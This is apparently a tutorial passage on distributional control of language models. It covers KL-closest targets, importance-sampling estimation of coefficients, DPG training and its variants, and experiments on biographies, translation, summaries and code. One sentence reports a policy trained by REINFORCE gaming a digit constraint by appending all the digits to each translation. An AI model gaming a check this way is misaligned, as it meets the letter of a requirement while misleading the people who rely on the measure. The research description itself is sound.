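The same calculation works for the biographies that Khalifa and colleagues studied, about 7.4% of which were about women. A target distribution in which 50% are about women has λ = 2.53 and lies 0.65 nats from the starting model. That is slightly closer than a model filtered for a property that half of its texts already have, which lies 0.69 nats away. By this measure the correction is small, even though it makes every biography of a woman nearly seven times as probable.

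### Adding constraints one at a time

The last column of the table applies both constraints together. We can get the same result in two steps. The sport constraint alone gives probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, with a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the original distribution. Requiring 50% female then changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, which is a further 0.51 nats from the distribution in the first step. The total is 2.12 nats, the same as when both constraints are applied at once.

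If p is the closest distribution to the base model a that meets some constraints, and a developer then adds more, the closest distribution to p that meets all the constraints is also the closest such distribution to a. This property, called transitivity, follows from the Pythagorean identity. For any distribution that meets the original constraints, the divergence from a exceeds the divergence from p by the fixed amount KL(p‖a), so the same distribution minimizes both.

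The second step must satisfy the old constraints as well as the new one. If we start with 50% of the texts about women and then only discard the texts without sport, 45% of the remaining texts are about women, because sport is less common in texts about women. Requiring both constraints in the second step gives 0.5 and 0.5 again, with a total divergence of 0.43 + 1.69 = 2.12 nats.

A reviewer asked Khalifa and colleagues whether constraints could be added later without starting over. They cited transitivity to answer yes, and added that the coefficients of the old constraints can be reused directly. The example shows that direct reuse doesn't always work. The coefficient for the female feature is 1.99 when that is the only constraint, but it must be ln 9 = 2.20 when the sport constraint also applies. The old coefficients are a sensible starting point for a new fit, but they may need to change.

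Transitivity is also a reason to measure closeness by KL divergence. KL is one of the f-divergences, a large class of measures that includes the χ² divergence and the Hellinger distance. For a single constraint on a share, these two would choose the same rescaled distribution as KL. But according to Csiszár and Shields, KL is the only f-divergence with the transitivity property. With any other, the target could depend on the order in which the developer added the constraints.

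### Closeness to the base model as a tie-breaker

Khalifa and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring the closest distribution, though the mathematics does not prove that it is the best one. Open-ended writing has no reference texts to compare with, so the pre-trained model is the standard for fluency, and earlier work had attributed degeneration to models that had moved too far from it.

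The target preserves the base model's relative probabilities among texts with the same features, because their scores contain the same exponential factor. If the base model assigns a clear sentence about a female scientist a million times the probability of a garbled one with the same features, so does the target. All the target's knowledge of language therefore comes from the base model, a. Jaynes's original principle uses a uniform distribution in place of the base model. The resulting target would give the two sentences equal probability, and nearly all of its probability would go to random strings of tokens that happened to meet the constraints.

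The target's variety also comes from the base model, a. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic verifiers to train models towards the filtered model. It states that closeness to the base model guarantees the preservation of all its diversity. This is right in that no correct answer disappears and correct answers keep their relative probabilities. But the target can still spread its probability unevenly. If 99% of the base model's correct proofs of a theorem use the same idea, then 99% of the target's proofs will use it too.

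For the same reason, the filtered model is a conservative target for problem solving. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, 1/A. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes an ingenious proof once in a billion attempts, the filtered model would write that proof once in ten million. Whether this matters depends on which solutions the base model can already produce. Kruszewski and colleagues cite studies finding that, given enough attempts, base models already produce the solutions that reinforcement learning seemed to have discovered. If that holds for the task at hand, little is lost by staying close to the base model, but closeness is the wrong criterion if the aim is to reach solutions that the base model would practically never write.

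The target keeps whatever the constraints don't cover, including the base model's faults. Among texts with a female character, the 50% target has the same distribution as the base model. Any stereotype in how the base model portrays women is therefore equally common among those texts, and appears in about four times as many texts overall. False statements, clichés and stereotypes unrelated to the constrained features stay as common as in the base model.

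Filtering amplifies errors in the features. Suppose 1% of the base model's texts have some property, and a detector accepts all of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the other texts. These false positives make up only about 1% of the base model's texts, but about half of the filtered model's, because the detector accepts almost as many texts without the property as with it. Every text from the filtered model satisfies b(x) = 1, but only about half have the property that the developer wanted. The detector has to be more accurate when the property is rarer.

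A developer can often remove an unwanted side effect with only a small increase in divergence from the original distribution, but noticing the side effect is harder. To keep sport at 20% while raising the female share to 50%, one adds the 20% as a second constraint. Because the two features overlap, no single rescaling satisfies both constraints. Csiszár and Shields describe a procedure called iterative scaling, which rescales for each constraint in turn and repeats. After the first round, sport is at 20% and the female share has fallen to 49.9%, and further rounds close the gap. The final probabilities are about 0.09, 0.11, 0.41 and 0.39, in the order of the table. The extra constraint adds less than a thousandth of a nat to the divergence.

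The developer can also change the starting point, because the theorem holds for any distribution that gives every text positive probability. In their experiments on bias, Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies and then measured closeness to the fine-tuned model, so that "close" meant close to how people are described on Wikipedia.

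## Estimating the coefficients by importance sampling

Every target except a purely pointwise one needs coefficients. A purely pointwise target's score is a(x)·b(x), and the code that Khalifa and colleagues released has a separate training class for this case that skips the calculation. For a single yes-or-no feature, the formula in the previous section gives λ once the developer has counted how many of the base model's texts have the feature. Overlapping features and graded scores have no such formula, so the developer has to search for coefficients that produce the required averages. Each step of the search requires the average of every feature under a target that the developer can't sample from.

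### Algorithm 1, step by step

Khalifa and colleagues estimate these averages from the base model's texts. Their Algorithm 1 has four steps:

1. Draw a large number N of texts from the base model and compute the features φ(x) of each text x.
2. Give each text the weight w(x) = exp(λ·φ(x)), where λ is still unknown.
3. Estimate the average of each feature under the target by μ̂(λ), the sum of w(x)·φ(x) over the N texts divided by the sum of w(x).
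4. Adjust λ by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between μ̂(λ) and the required averages μ.

The weight in step 2 is the importance weight P(x)/q(x), where the proposal q is the base model a. Since P(x) is a(x)·exp(λ·φ(x)), a(x) cancels and leaves exp(λ·φ(x)). The calculation therefore doesn't use the base model's probabilities, and texts with the same features have the same weight. The texts and their features stay fixed while λ changes, so the search for λ requires only one round of text generation.

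In the biography experiment, N was 20,000. If 7.4% of the base model's biographies are about women, a typical sample contains 1,480 of them and 18,520 others. With λ = 0, every text has weight 1 and the estimated share of women is 7.4%. With λ = 1, each biography of a woman has weight 2.7 and the estimated share is 17.8%. The share rises to 37.1% with λ = 2 and reaches 50% at λ = 2.53, where each biography of a woman counts as much as 12.5 other biographies.

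(Khalifa and colleagues measured the starting share with nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. The share in the unrestricted samples that Algorithm 1 calls for may have been slightly different.)

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The average of a feature under the target equals the base model's average of w(x)·φ(x), divided by Z. Z is the sum of a(x)·w(x) over all texts, which is the base model's average of w(x). In the biography example, Z is 0.074 × 12.5 + 0.926 ≈ 1.85. When the two sums in step 3 are each divided by N, one estimates Z times the average we want and the other estimates Z. Their ratio estimates the average, so we can fit the coefficients without knowing Z. Training the policy does use a separate estimate of Z.

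This is self-normalised importance sampling. Its drawback is bias, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. With a sample of one text, the weight cancels and the estimate is either 1 or 0, so it averages 7.4% whatever λ is. At λ = 2.53, where the correct answer is 50%, the estimate averages 34% with ten texts and 48.4% with a hundred. With 20,000 texts the bias is less than 0.01 percentage points. The estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the right answer as N grows. Khalifa and colleagues cite a textbook by Art Owen for this standard result.

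The fitted coefficients also vary from one set of samples to another. Smith and colleagues, who fit the same coefficients, show that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it requires four times as many samples. In the biography example, the standard error of λ is about 0.027 and its bias about 0.0003, so almost all of the error is random.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because a few heavy texts dominate the average. The effective sample size measures the loss:

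effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is N if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one text has nearly all the weight. In the biography example, the weights add up to 37,040 and their squares to about 250,000, which gives an effective sample size of about 5,500. The estimated share of women has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, the same as it would have with 5,500 texts drawn from the target itself.

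Moving the share from 7.4% to 50% reduces the effective sample size by nearly three quarters, but that still leaves plenty. If the search runs until the weighted average is exactly 50%, the true share of women in the fitted target will be between 48.7% and 51.3% about 95% of the time.

For a single yes-or-no feature with base satisfaction rate A and required share μ, the formula becomes

effective sample size ≈ N / ( μ²/A + (1−μ)²/(1−A) ).

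With μ = 1 this is A·N, the number of texts in the sample that have the feature.

A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the fit is good. Suppose a developer wants half of all texts to contain "Wikileaks", which GPT-2 writes in about 0.008% of its texts. A sample of 20,000 will contain the word 1.6 times on average, and about one sample in five won't contain it at all. In such a sample every weight is 1, so the effective sample size is a perfect 20,000, but the estimated share is zero for every λ and the fit is impossible. (Khalifa and colleagues used "Wikileaks" only in a pointwise constraint, which avoids the problem.)

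### Rare features and many constraints

One of the mixed constraints in the paper's experiments required every biography to be about a scientist and half of them to be about women. Only 1.2% of the starting model's biographies were about scientists, or about 240 in a sample of 20,000. If women are as rare among the scientists as in the rest of the sample, perhaps 18 of the 240 are women. The coefficient for the female feature then depends almost entirely on those 18 texts, and the effective sample size among the scientists would then be about 66.

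Chance then has a large effect. Suppose the sample contains 12 women among the 240 scientists instead of 18. The search then finds a larger coefficient, and the true share of women among scientists in the fitted target is about 60%. With 24 women it is about 42%. In both cases the weighted average on the sample used for fitting can still match 50% exactly, so the developer has to check the coefficients on a fresh sample to detect the error.

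Having many constraints can cause the same problem even if none of the features is rare. Smith and colleagues tested this on an artificial model with k independent yes-or-no features, each with a base rate of 50% and a required share of 80%. They fitted the coefficients to 100,000 samples. The method worked well for fewer than 10 features, but for more than 30 the fit was usually infeasible, meaning no reweighting of the samples could produce the required averages.

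This follows from the formula for effective sample size. One constraint of this kind divides the effective sample size by 1.36, which is harmless, but the features are independent, so the factors multiply. Ten constraints reduce 100,000 samples to about 4,600 effective ones, and thirty reduce them to about ten. In an experiment on protein structures with 2,500 samples, Smith and colleagues had to cut the constraints from 99 to 15 to make the fit feasible.

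### A stopping rule that accepts 40% for 50%

Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ when the squared distance between the estimated and required averages fell below 0.01, a threshold they give in a footnote and in their table of settings. With one constraint, the estimated average could still be off by up to 0.1, or 10 percentage points. This is about fifteen times the standard error from 20,000 samples.

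If the search starts at λ = 0, the estimated share of women rises toward 50%, and the search can stop as soon as that share passes 40%. With plain gradient descent and the published step size of 0.5, this would happen after a little over 50 steps, with λ at about 2.1 instead of 2.5. The fitted target would then contain only about 40% women, and so would a policy that matched it perfectly. The trained model reached about 36%, so part of its shortfall would come from the target rather than the training.

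This is an inference from the published rule. Khalifa and colleagues don't report the coefficients they obtained, and an optimiser that took larger steps could have come closer to 50%. The README for their code lists the number of samples for fitting λ among the main settings but doesn't mention the tolerance.

With several constraints, the sum of the squared errors must stay below 0.01. In the experiment that required 40% art and 40% science, a target with 35% art and 32% science would have passed if the other two shares were exact. For the mixed constraint of 100% sports and 50% women, a target with 93% sports and 43% women would have passed.

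A stricter tolerance would have added almost no computation, since each extra step only reweights texts that the program has already generated and scored. The exact formula for λ would have made the search unnecessary for the single constraint on women.

### A better objective for the search

The squared distance is also slow to minimise by gradient descent when features are rare. Its gradient contains the factor μ̂(1−μ̂), the variance of the feature under the current weights, which is tiny when μ̂ is near 0 or 1. If a feature appears in 0.1% of texts and its required share is 50%, λ needs to rise from 0 to 6.9, but the first step with a step size of 0.5 raises it by only 0.0005.

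Smith and colleagues instead choose λ to maximise

λ·μ − log( average of exp(λ·φ(x)) over the N texts ).

The slope of this expression is μ − μ̂(λ), the difference between the required and estimated averages, so it is zero exactly when they match. The expression is also concave, so any local maximum is also the global one, and standard solvers find it whenever a maximum exists. In the example with a feature at 0.1%, the first step with the same step size raises λ by 0.25, which is 500 times as far.

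Kruszewski and colleagues use the same slope in the *disco* toolkit. They derive it by minimising the forward KL divergence from the target to the distribution with the current coefficients. Changing the objective speeds up the search but can't add information missing from the sample.

### More samples, or a better proposal

The simplest way to improve a poor sample is to draw more texts. To fit the share of women among scientists as precisely as the share of women among all biographies, a developer would need about 1.7 million texts from the starting model instead of 20,000. Generating a million texts with GPT-2 took Khalifa and colleagues about 48 hours.

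Sampling from a proposal q that produces the rare texts more often reduces the number of samples needed. The weight of a text is then a(x)·exp(λ·φ(x))/q(x), which requires computing the text's probability under both models. If three quarters of the proposal's texts are about scientists, a sample of 20,000 contains 15,000 such texts, and about 1,100 of those are about women, provided the proposal hasn't changed the proportion of women among scientists.

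But the new weights also have to correct every other difference between the two models, including differences in style and vocabulary unrelated to the constraint. Suppose the models' log-probabilities differ by a random amount at each token, with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. Over 40 tokens, these differences alone would cut the effective sample size to about a fifth of N. Using the base model as the proposal avoids this loss, because the weights then depend only on the features. A specialised proposal is therefore worthwhile for rare features, but for common ones it can be worse than the base model.

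Adding constraints one at a time can produce such a proposal. A developer could first train a policy to write about scientists, then use it as the proposal when fitting the coefficient for women. Khalifa and colleagues suggest something similar for training. They expect a policy trained on the old constraints to be a better starting point for the new target than the base model, since the old target is at least as close to the new one as the base model is. They add that they can't prove the same for the policy, because it only approximates the old target.

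When some constraints are pointwise and others are distributional, a developer can also discard the sampled texts that violate the pointwise constraints and fit coefficients only for the distributional ones. This gives the exact target as long as the distributional constraints don't rule out any further texts. It removes the coefficients that would otherwise grow without limit, but it doesn't increase the number of useful texts.

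Smith and colleagues also propose a method that trains the model without estimating coefficients. It minimizes the squared distance between the model's averages and the required ones, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the artificial test, it removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, although the model moved further from the base model than necessary. The developer has to choose the strength of the penalty by trial, repeating the training for each candidate value.

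### What the disco toolkit does

In the *disco* toolkit, a developer passes a list of features and their required averages to `constrain`, which returns the target as a score. For distributional constraints, the toolkit fits the coefficients by self-normalised importance sampling, with samples from the base model or another proposal.

The toolkit's documentation, Naver Labs Europe's *distributions package*, gives defaults of 512 samples, at most 1,000 iterations and a tolerance of 0.00001. This tolerance is stricter than 0.01, whether it applies to the error itself or to its square. But 512 samples give a noisy estimate. In the biography example, roughly 38 would be about women, and the standard error of their share in the fitted target would be about 4 percentage points. The defaults therefore combine a strict stopping rule with a noisy estimate, the opposite of what Khalifa and colleagues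 did. Developers can change both settings, and they need more samples for rare features.

An example in the README for *disco* shows how easily this can go wrong. It requires half of GPT-2's texts to include "amazing". Kruszewski and colleagues put the word's original frequency at about 0.1%, in which case 60% of samples of 512 texts don't contain it. (Khalifa and colleagues found it in 0.46% of a million GPT-2 texts, which would reduce the chance of a sample without it to about 9%.) If the sample doesn't contain the word, the published update rule and the default step size of 0.05 would keep raising λ by 0.025 per iteration, to about 25 after 1,000 iterations. Practically every text from the resulting target distribution would contain "amazing", instead of half.

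The toolkit also extends distributional constraints to models that respond to prompts. It uses the same coefficients for every prompt and fits them so that each feature has the required average over all prompts together. In one demonstration, Kruszewski and colleagues required a chatbot to average 0.8 on each of four personality scores, and used a list of icebreaker questions to fit one coefficient per score.

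Such a constraint wouldn't change the model in the earlier example of nurses and engineers. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the base model makes 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers women, the overall share of women is already 50%, so the fitted coefficient is zero. Since features in *disco* can depend on the prompt, a developer could define one feature for female nurses and another for female engineers, each with a required average of 25% over all prompts. Each occupation would then have its own coefficient and be 50% women, but each coefficient would be estimated from only that occupation's samples.

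## Training a policy to imitate the target

Once the coefficients are known, a developer can score any text under the target p but can't generate texts from it. The developer therefore trains a policy π until its probabilities approach those of p. Distributional control measures the distance between them by the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π). For pointwise constraints the reverse KL is infinite, as explained earlier, so it couldn't guide training.

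### From the forward KL to an update rule

The forward KL is a difference of two sums:

KL(p‖π) = sum over x of p(x) · log p(x) − sum over x of p(x) · log π(x).

Only the second sum depends on the policy. With its minus sign, it is the cross-entropy from the target to the policy, CE(p, π), so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. In the four-kind example with the 50% female constraint, the base model's cross-entropy is 1.60 nats. Training can reduce this to 1.17 nats, the entropy of the target. The difference, 0.43 nats, is the base model's forward KL.

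The target stays the same during training, so the gradient is

∇CE(p, π) = − sum over x of p(x) · ∇ log π(x).

To lower the cross-entropy, the parameters should therefore move in the direction ∇ log π(x), averaged over texts drawn from the target. Importance sampling can estimate this average from a proposal q. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x), and writing p(x) as P(x)/Z, gives

sum over x of p(x) · ∇ log π(x) = (1/Z) · average over texts x from q of P(x)/q(x) · ∇ log π(x).

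The factor 1/Z is the same for every text. It affects only the size of the step, so the developer can leave it out and adjust the learning rate α instead:

change in parameters = α · P(x)/q(x) · ∇ log π(x).

This is the distributional policy gradient (DPG) of Parshakova and colleagues, with the weight P(x)/q(x) in place of REINFORCE's reward.

The update has the same average direction for every proposal that can produce all the texts in the target, but its noise varies between proposals.

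### One update on the four-kind example

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each kind of text, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Adding ∇ log π(x) to the logits raises the logit of the sampled kind x by 1 − π(x) and lowers every other logit by the probability of its kind. Let the policy and the proposal both start as the base model.

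A batch of 100 texts that exactly matches the base model's proportions contains 12 texts with a female character and 88 without. For the 50% target, each of the 12 has weight exp(1.99) = 7.33 and each of the 88 has weight 1. Each group therefore has a total weight of 88, the even split that the constraint requires. Averaging the 100 updates with a learning rate of 0.1 gives the following result.

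| Kind of text | Policy before | Weight | Change in logit | Policy after | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, female | 0.020 | 7.33 | +0.011 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Sport, not female | 0.180 | 1 | −0.014 | 0.184 | 0.102 |
| Other, female | 0.100 | 7.33 | +0.056 | 0.109 | 0.417 |
| Other, not female | 0.700 | 1 | −0.053 | 0.686 | 0.398 |

The share of texts with a female character rises from 12% to 13%, and the forward KL falls from 0.43 to 0.40 nats. The probability of "sport, not female" briefly rises when it should fall. Its logit falls, but the logit of the largest kind falls by more, and some of the probability that kind loses goes to "sport, not female". Later updates reverse this, because the average change in each logit is α · Z · (p(x) − π(x)), which is zero for every kind only when the policy equals the target.

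A single text gives a much noisier estimate of the update. At the same learning rate, one "other, female" text would raise the female share from 12% to 27%, while one "other, not female" text would lower it to 11.7%. Training therefore averages over large batches, and Khalifa and colleagues used 2,048 texts per update.

### KL-adaptive DPG, line by line

Parshakova and colleagues first sampled texts from the policy itself, which changes after every update. Training had difficulty converging, and they suspected that the changing source of samples was part of the reason. They got much better results by keeping the proposal fixed and replacing it with the current policy only when the policy had become better at predicting a validation set.

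Khalifa and colleagues had no validation set, because nobody has texts from the target. Their version, KL-adaptive DPG, estimates the two divergences from the target instead:

1. Set the policy π and the proposal q to the base model, and set the running estimate of Z to zero.
2. Draw K texts from q and update π with the DPG rule, leaving q unchanged.
3. Average the weights P(x)/q(x) of the K texts. This average is an unbiased estimate of Z, because the sum of q(x) · P(x)/q(x) over all texts is the sum of P(x).
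4. Combine it with the estimates from earlier iterations into a running mean.
5. Estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q) from the same K texts.
6. If π is closer to the target than q is, copy π into q. Then return to step 2.

The published settings are K = 20,480 texts and 2,048 texts per batch, which implies ten updates between tests.

Step 5 uses importance sampling again. Replacing p(x) with P(x)/Z in the definition of the divergence gives

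KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) · average over texts x from q of P(x)/q(x) · log( P(x)/π(x) ).

Replacing π with q inside the logarithm of the same formula gives KL(p‖q). In the four-kind example, Z is 1.76. After the first update, the divergence is 0.40 for the policy and 0.43 for the proposal, so the algorithm would replace the proposal with the policy.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the running estimate of Z has no influence on this decision:

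KL(p‖π) − KL(p‖q) = (1/Z) · average over texts x from q of P(x)/q(x) · log( q(x)/π(x) ).

The term log Z cancels, and 1/Z is positive, so an error in Z changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Reporting how far the policy is from the target still requires an accurate Z. Khalifa and colleagues estimate Z with a running mean to make use of all the texts generated during training. But a plain mean gives poor estimates from early iterations as much weight as better ones from later iterations.

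In the published pseudocode, the test uses the same texts the policy was just trained on. This biases the test in the policy's favour, because the policy may have become better at predicting those texts without getting closer to the target. The bias is likely to be worst for rare features, when only a handful of texts have any weight. Testing on a fresh sample would remove the bias but require generating more texts.

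### What a better proposal gains

Suppose every text must contain "Vampire", which appears in about 0.009% of GPT-2's texts. If an iteration samples 20,480 texts from the base model, only about two will contain the word. All the others have weight zero, so ten updates depend on those two texts. If the word instead appears in 10% of the proposal's texts, about 2,000 texts contribute, each with a much smaller weight.

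Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributes. They trained on three single-word constraints, "US" (found in roughly one in 100 of GPT-2's texts), "Paris" (one in 1,000) and "Vampire" (one in 10,000). One version never replaced the proposal. Another used the KL test to decide when to replace it, and a third used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Each version ran for 10,000 updates with three random seeds.

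Both adaptive versions converged much faster than the fixed one, and the gap widened as the word became rarer. The choice between KL and total variation made little difference.

The ablation covers only pointwise constraints on single words. The gain is probably smaller for a target such as making 50% of biographies about women, because the effective sample size of the base model's texts is already more than a quarter of the number of texts.

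### A baseline to reduce the noise

Suppose the policy already matches the target and also serves as the proposal. The weight P(x)/π(x) is then Z for every text, so each sampled text still contributes a gradient in its own direction. These gradients cancel on average but not within a finite batch, so the updates keep changing a policy that is already correct.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, remove this noise by borrowing the idea of a baseline from reinforcement learning. They subtract Z from the weight:

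change in parameters = α · [ P(x)/π(x) − Z ] · ∇ log π(x).

The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because ∇ log π(x) averages to zero over the policy's own texts. That average is the sum of π(x) · ∇ log π(x), which equals the sum of ∇π(x), and this sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The same argument applies when the texts come from a separate proposal q and the weight is P(x)/q(x) − Z · π(x)/q(x).

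At the start of the four-kind example, subtracting Z = 1.76 changes the weights from 7.33 and 1 to 5.57 and −0.76. Texts without a female character now become less probable when the policy samples them. Once the policy matches the target, every weight is zero.

The usual baseline in reinforcement learning changes as the policy improves, so it needs a new estimate after each update. Z depends only on the target, so it stays the same throughout training, and estimates from all iterations can be combined into one running mean. The accuracy of that mean affects the updates here.

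The baseline helps more as training progresses. Suppose a share s of the policy's texts meets a pointwise constraint, with the same relative probabilities as in the target. If the policy is its own proposal, valid texts have weight A/s and the others have weight zero, where A is the base satisfaction rate. The average squared weight is A²/s without the baseline and A²(1−s)/s with it, so the baseline removes a share s of the average. That is 1% when one text in a hundred meets the constraint and 90% when nine in ten do. The baseline can't solve the initial problem of finding valid texts when they are rare.

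Korbak and colleagues compared training GPT-2 with and without the baseline on ten tasks. The table gives the final results for the six pointwise tasks.

| Every text must | Satisfied, no baseline | Satisfied, baseline | Forward KL, no baseline | Forward KL, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "amazing" | 65% | 69% | 2.57 | 2.10 |
| Contain "WikiLeaks" | 75% | 77% | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Contain a science word | 52% | 54% | 2.27 | 1.78 |
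| Contain a politics word | 58% | 49% | 2.70 | 2.01 |
| Be positive | 59% | 60% | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Be negative | 52% | 51% | 1.72 | 1.66 |

On the politics constraint, adding the baseline moved the policy closer to the target, even though the policy met the constraint less often. This can happen because the forward KL for a pointwise constraint is the sum of two terms. The first is log(1/s), where s is the fraction of the policy's texts that meet the constraint, and the second is the divergence between the target and the policy's valid texts. With the baseline, log(1/0.49) accounts for only 0.71 of the 2.01 nats. The rest comes from writing valid texts in the wrong proportions, and the baseline reduced that part from about 2.2 to 1.3 nats.

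The four tasks on biographies, two distributional and two mixed, are harder to judge. Korbak and colleagues state that the baseline brought the policy closer to the target in all ten tasks, but in their own figures the divergence rises from 0.24 to 0.87 for the mixed constraint on sport and women. For the mixed constraint on science and women, they list a divergence of 0.00 between the target and the original model, which is impossible because the original model is far from meeting the constraint. At least some of these estimates are unreliable, presumably because few sampled texts had much weight.

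The baseline's benefit was clearest with small batches. Using 256 texts per batch, Korbak and colleagues needed about a million texts with the baseline for half of the policy's output to contain "amazing", and they never reached half without it. With the baseline and 2,048 texts per batch, they needed four million.

### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

A simpler way to train towards a pointwise target is to generate many texts from the base model, keep the valid ones, and fine-tune the model on them. This is DPG with the base model as a fixed proposal q, because the weight is then a(x) · b(x)/a(x) = b(x), which is 1 for valid texts and 0 for the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues also note, for models that learn from verifiers, that DPG with a fixed set of base-model samples reduces to rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

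Filtering the base model's samples also works for distributional constraints. To build a pool of biographies in which half are about women, a developer could keep every biography of a woman and a random 8% of the others, because the target raises the weight of women's biographies relative to the others by a factor of 12.5. About 15% of the base model's texts would remain, and they would be exact samples from the target.

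Parshakova and colleagues compared DPG with this approach, which they call distillation, on their strings of zeros and ones. On average, DPG's cross-entropy on test strings was 0.4% to 1.9% higher than distillation's, while its samples contained the required pattern 2% to 25% more often. The two methods are therefore about equally good when samples from the target are easy to get. Distillation also has the stability of supervised training.

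An adaptive proposal is more sample-efficient than a fixed one because its share of useful texts grows as the policy improves, while a fixed proposal produces valid texts at the base satisfaction rate throughout training. Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, and only about 4,600 contained "amazing". A policy that uses the word in half of its texts would produce 500,000 from the same number of samples.

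The other difference is overfitting. A developer with only a few thousand valid texts must train on them repeatedly, and the model begins to memorise them, whereas DPG keeps drawing new texts. Khalifa and colleagues held out 500 of their 4,600 texts for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. Validation loss was lowest when about 56% of the model's output contained "amazing". Further training raised both this share and the validation loss.

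Korbak and colleagues' results for "amazing", 65% without the baseline and 69% with it, suggest that DPG can do better. But those runs generated about 2.3 million texts rather than one million, and the experiments differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Khalifa and colleagues tried fine-tuning on filtered texts only for this word. For the 50% women constraint, where 15% of the texts would pass the filter, it would have been an informative comparison and taken little compute.

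### One target and one Z for each prompt

In their work on conditional language models, Korbak and colleagues give each prompt c its own target:

P_c(x) = a(x|c) · b(x,c), with its own normaliser Z_c.

Here b(x,c) is 1 if the response x is acceptable for the prompt c. For a summary, this could depend on whether the names in it also appear in the source document. Their algorithm, conditional DPG, trains one policy to minimise the average cross-entropy from these targets over the prompts. For a response sampled from the policy, the weight is

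P_c(x) / ( Z_c · π(x|c) ).

The developer can no longer leave out the normaliser Z_c, because it differs between prompts. Suppose the base model responds acceptably to one prompt half the time and to another once in 200 attempts. Without division by Z_c, the easy prompt would have a hundred times as much influence on the average update as the hard one, even though the policy has more to learn from the hard one.

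In each round, conditional DPG draws 32 prompts and samples 32 or 64 responses to each from the current policy. It estimates Z_c for each prompt by averaging P_c(x)/π(x|c) over that prompt's responses, adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and updates the policy on all the responses in shuffled order. KL-adaptive DPG instead samples from a separate proposal, which stays fixed until a test triggers its replacement.

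Because Z_c is estimated from the same responses that it normalises, the weights for one prompt add up to roughly the number of responses, unless none is acceptable, in which case the prompt contributes nothing to that round. This is self-normalised importance sampling, with the small-sample bias described earlier. If only one of 32 responses is acceptable, it gets a weight of about 32, whatever its probability under the base model.

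### Translation, summaries and code

Korbak and colleagues tested conditional DPG on three kinds of task, with 5,000 prompts for training and another 5,000 for evaluation for each. They compared it with REINFORCE, reward training under a KL penalty, and a version of DPG that used one constant for all prompts instead of a separate Z_c for each. None of the methods used human-written responses during training.

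The translation experiment used T5-small, a small text-to-text model from Google, on English sentences from European Parliament proceedings. A French translation was acceptable if every number word in the source, such as "two", appeared as a digit. Only 0.6% of the original model's translations were acceptable. If that rate were the same for every sentence, about 82% of the prompts in the first round would have had no acceptable translation among their 32 samples.

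Conditional DPG nevertheless raised the rate to about 70% and nearly halved the average divergence from the targets. Translation quality, measured by overlap with reference translations, hardly fell. The version with a constant Z did much worse. REINFORCE met the constraint by appending all the digits to the end of each translation, and reward training with a KL penalty did not improve on the original model.

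Korbak and colleagues generated the translations for evaluation by beam search, which looks for a highly probable output instead of sampling. The training objective concerns random samples from the policy, which might not achieve the same 70%.

The summarisation experiment used the same model on news articles. A summary had to contain at least four named entities, such as people, places and organisations, all of which had to appear in the article. After training, summaries contained more entities on average, a larger share of them came from the article, and the summaries included more of the entities found in human-written ones. Overlap with the human-written summaries also increased, although the constraint didn't refer to them. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the original model had mentioned too few correct entities, which the constraint happened to fix. The constraint doesn't check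 whether the summary makes true statements about the entities it names.

The code experiments used the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an openly available model similar in design to GPT-3. Each prompt was the first line of a Python function, with its name and arguments, and the model had to write the rest. In one experiment the function had to compile, and in another it had to follow PEP8, the standard Python style guide. Conditional DPG raised the share of functions that compiled from about 40% to about 65%. Training on the style constraint reduced violations from an initial average of about four per function. It also increased the share of functions that compiled, because many style violations are syntax errors too.

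A function can compile and still be useless, since the test covers only its syntax. Korbak and colleagues also measured the length of the functions and the number of elements in their syntax trees. Neither changed much, so the policy probably hadn't just learned to write trivial functions, but they didn't test whether the functions did what their names suggested.

The comparison with a constant Z supports the explanation for dividing by Z_c. Using the constant did little harm for code, especially with the compilation constraint, but much more for summaries, where training became unstable and the divergence from the targets began to rise again after about 500 rounds. Korbak and colleagues found that Z_c varied less between prompts for code than for summaries, as expected if the constant caused the harm.

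### The same update with automatic verifiers

Kruszewski and colleagues apply this scheme to theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The prompt c is a theorem, and b(x,c) is 1 if the proof x is correct. Z_c is the base satisfaction rate for that theorem, which a developer can estimate from the base model's attempts. If the base model never proves a theorem, the filtered model for that theorem doesn't exist, so the method has no target.

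Their version of the forward-KL update gives each proof the weight p(x)/π(x) − 1, where the 1 is the baseline of Korbak and colleagues divided by Z_c. In practice, they cap this weight and use the average weight of the other attempts at the same theorem as a further baseline. The cap prevents a few proofs from dominating a batch, but it also weakens the updates that would do most to raise the probability of correct proofs the policy produces far too rarely.

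*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates the forward KL within the group of answers that the policy has just generated for one prompt, which avoids estimating a normaliser over all possible answers. GRPO already samples answers in groups, so the method fits into existing training programs. However, a correct answer that the policy never samples has no effect on the update.

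## Degeneration and the comparison with reward training

Training a model towards a goal can damage what it learned in pre-training. Researchers call this degeneration. The model may write broken text, repeat itself within a text, or write the same text across many samples. The last fault is easy to miss because each copy can be good on its own.

### Three faults and the metrics that detect them

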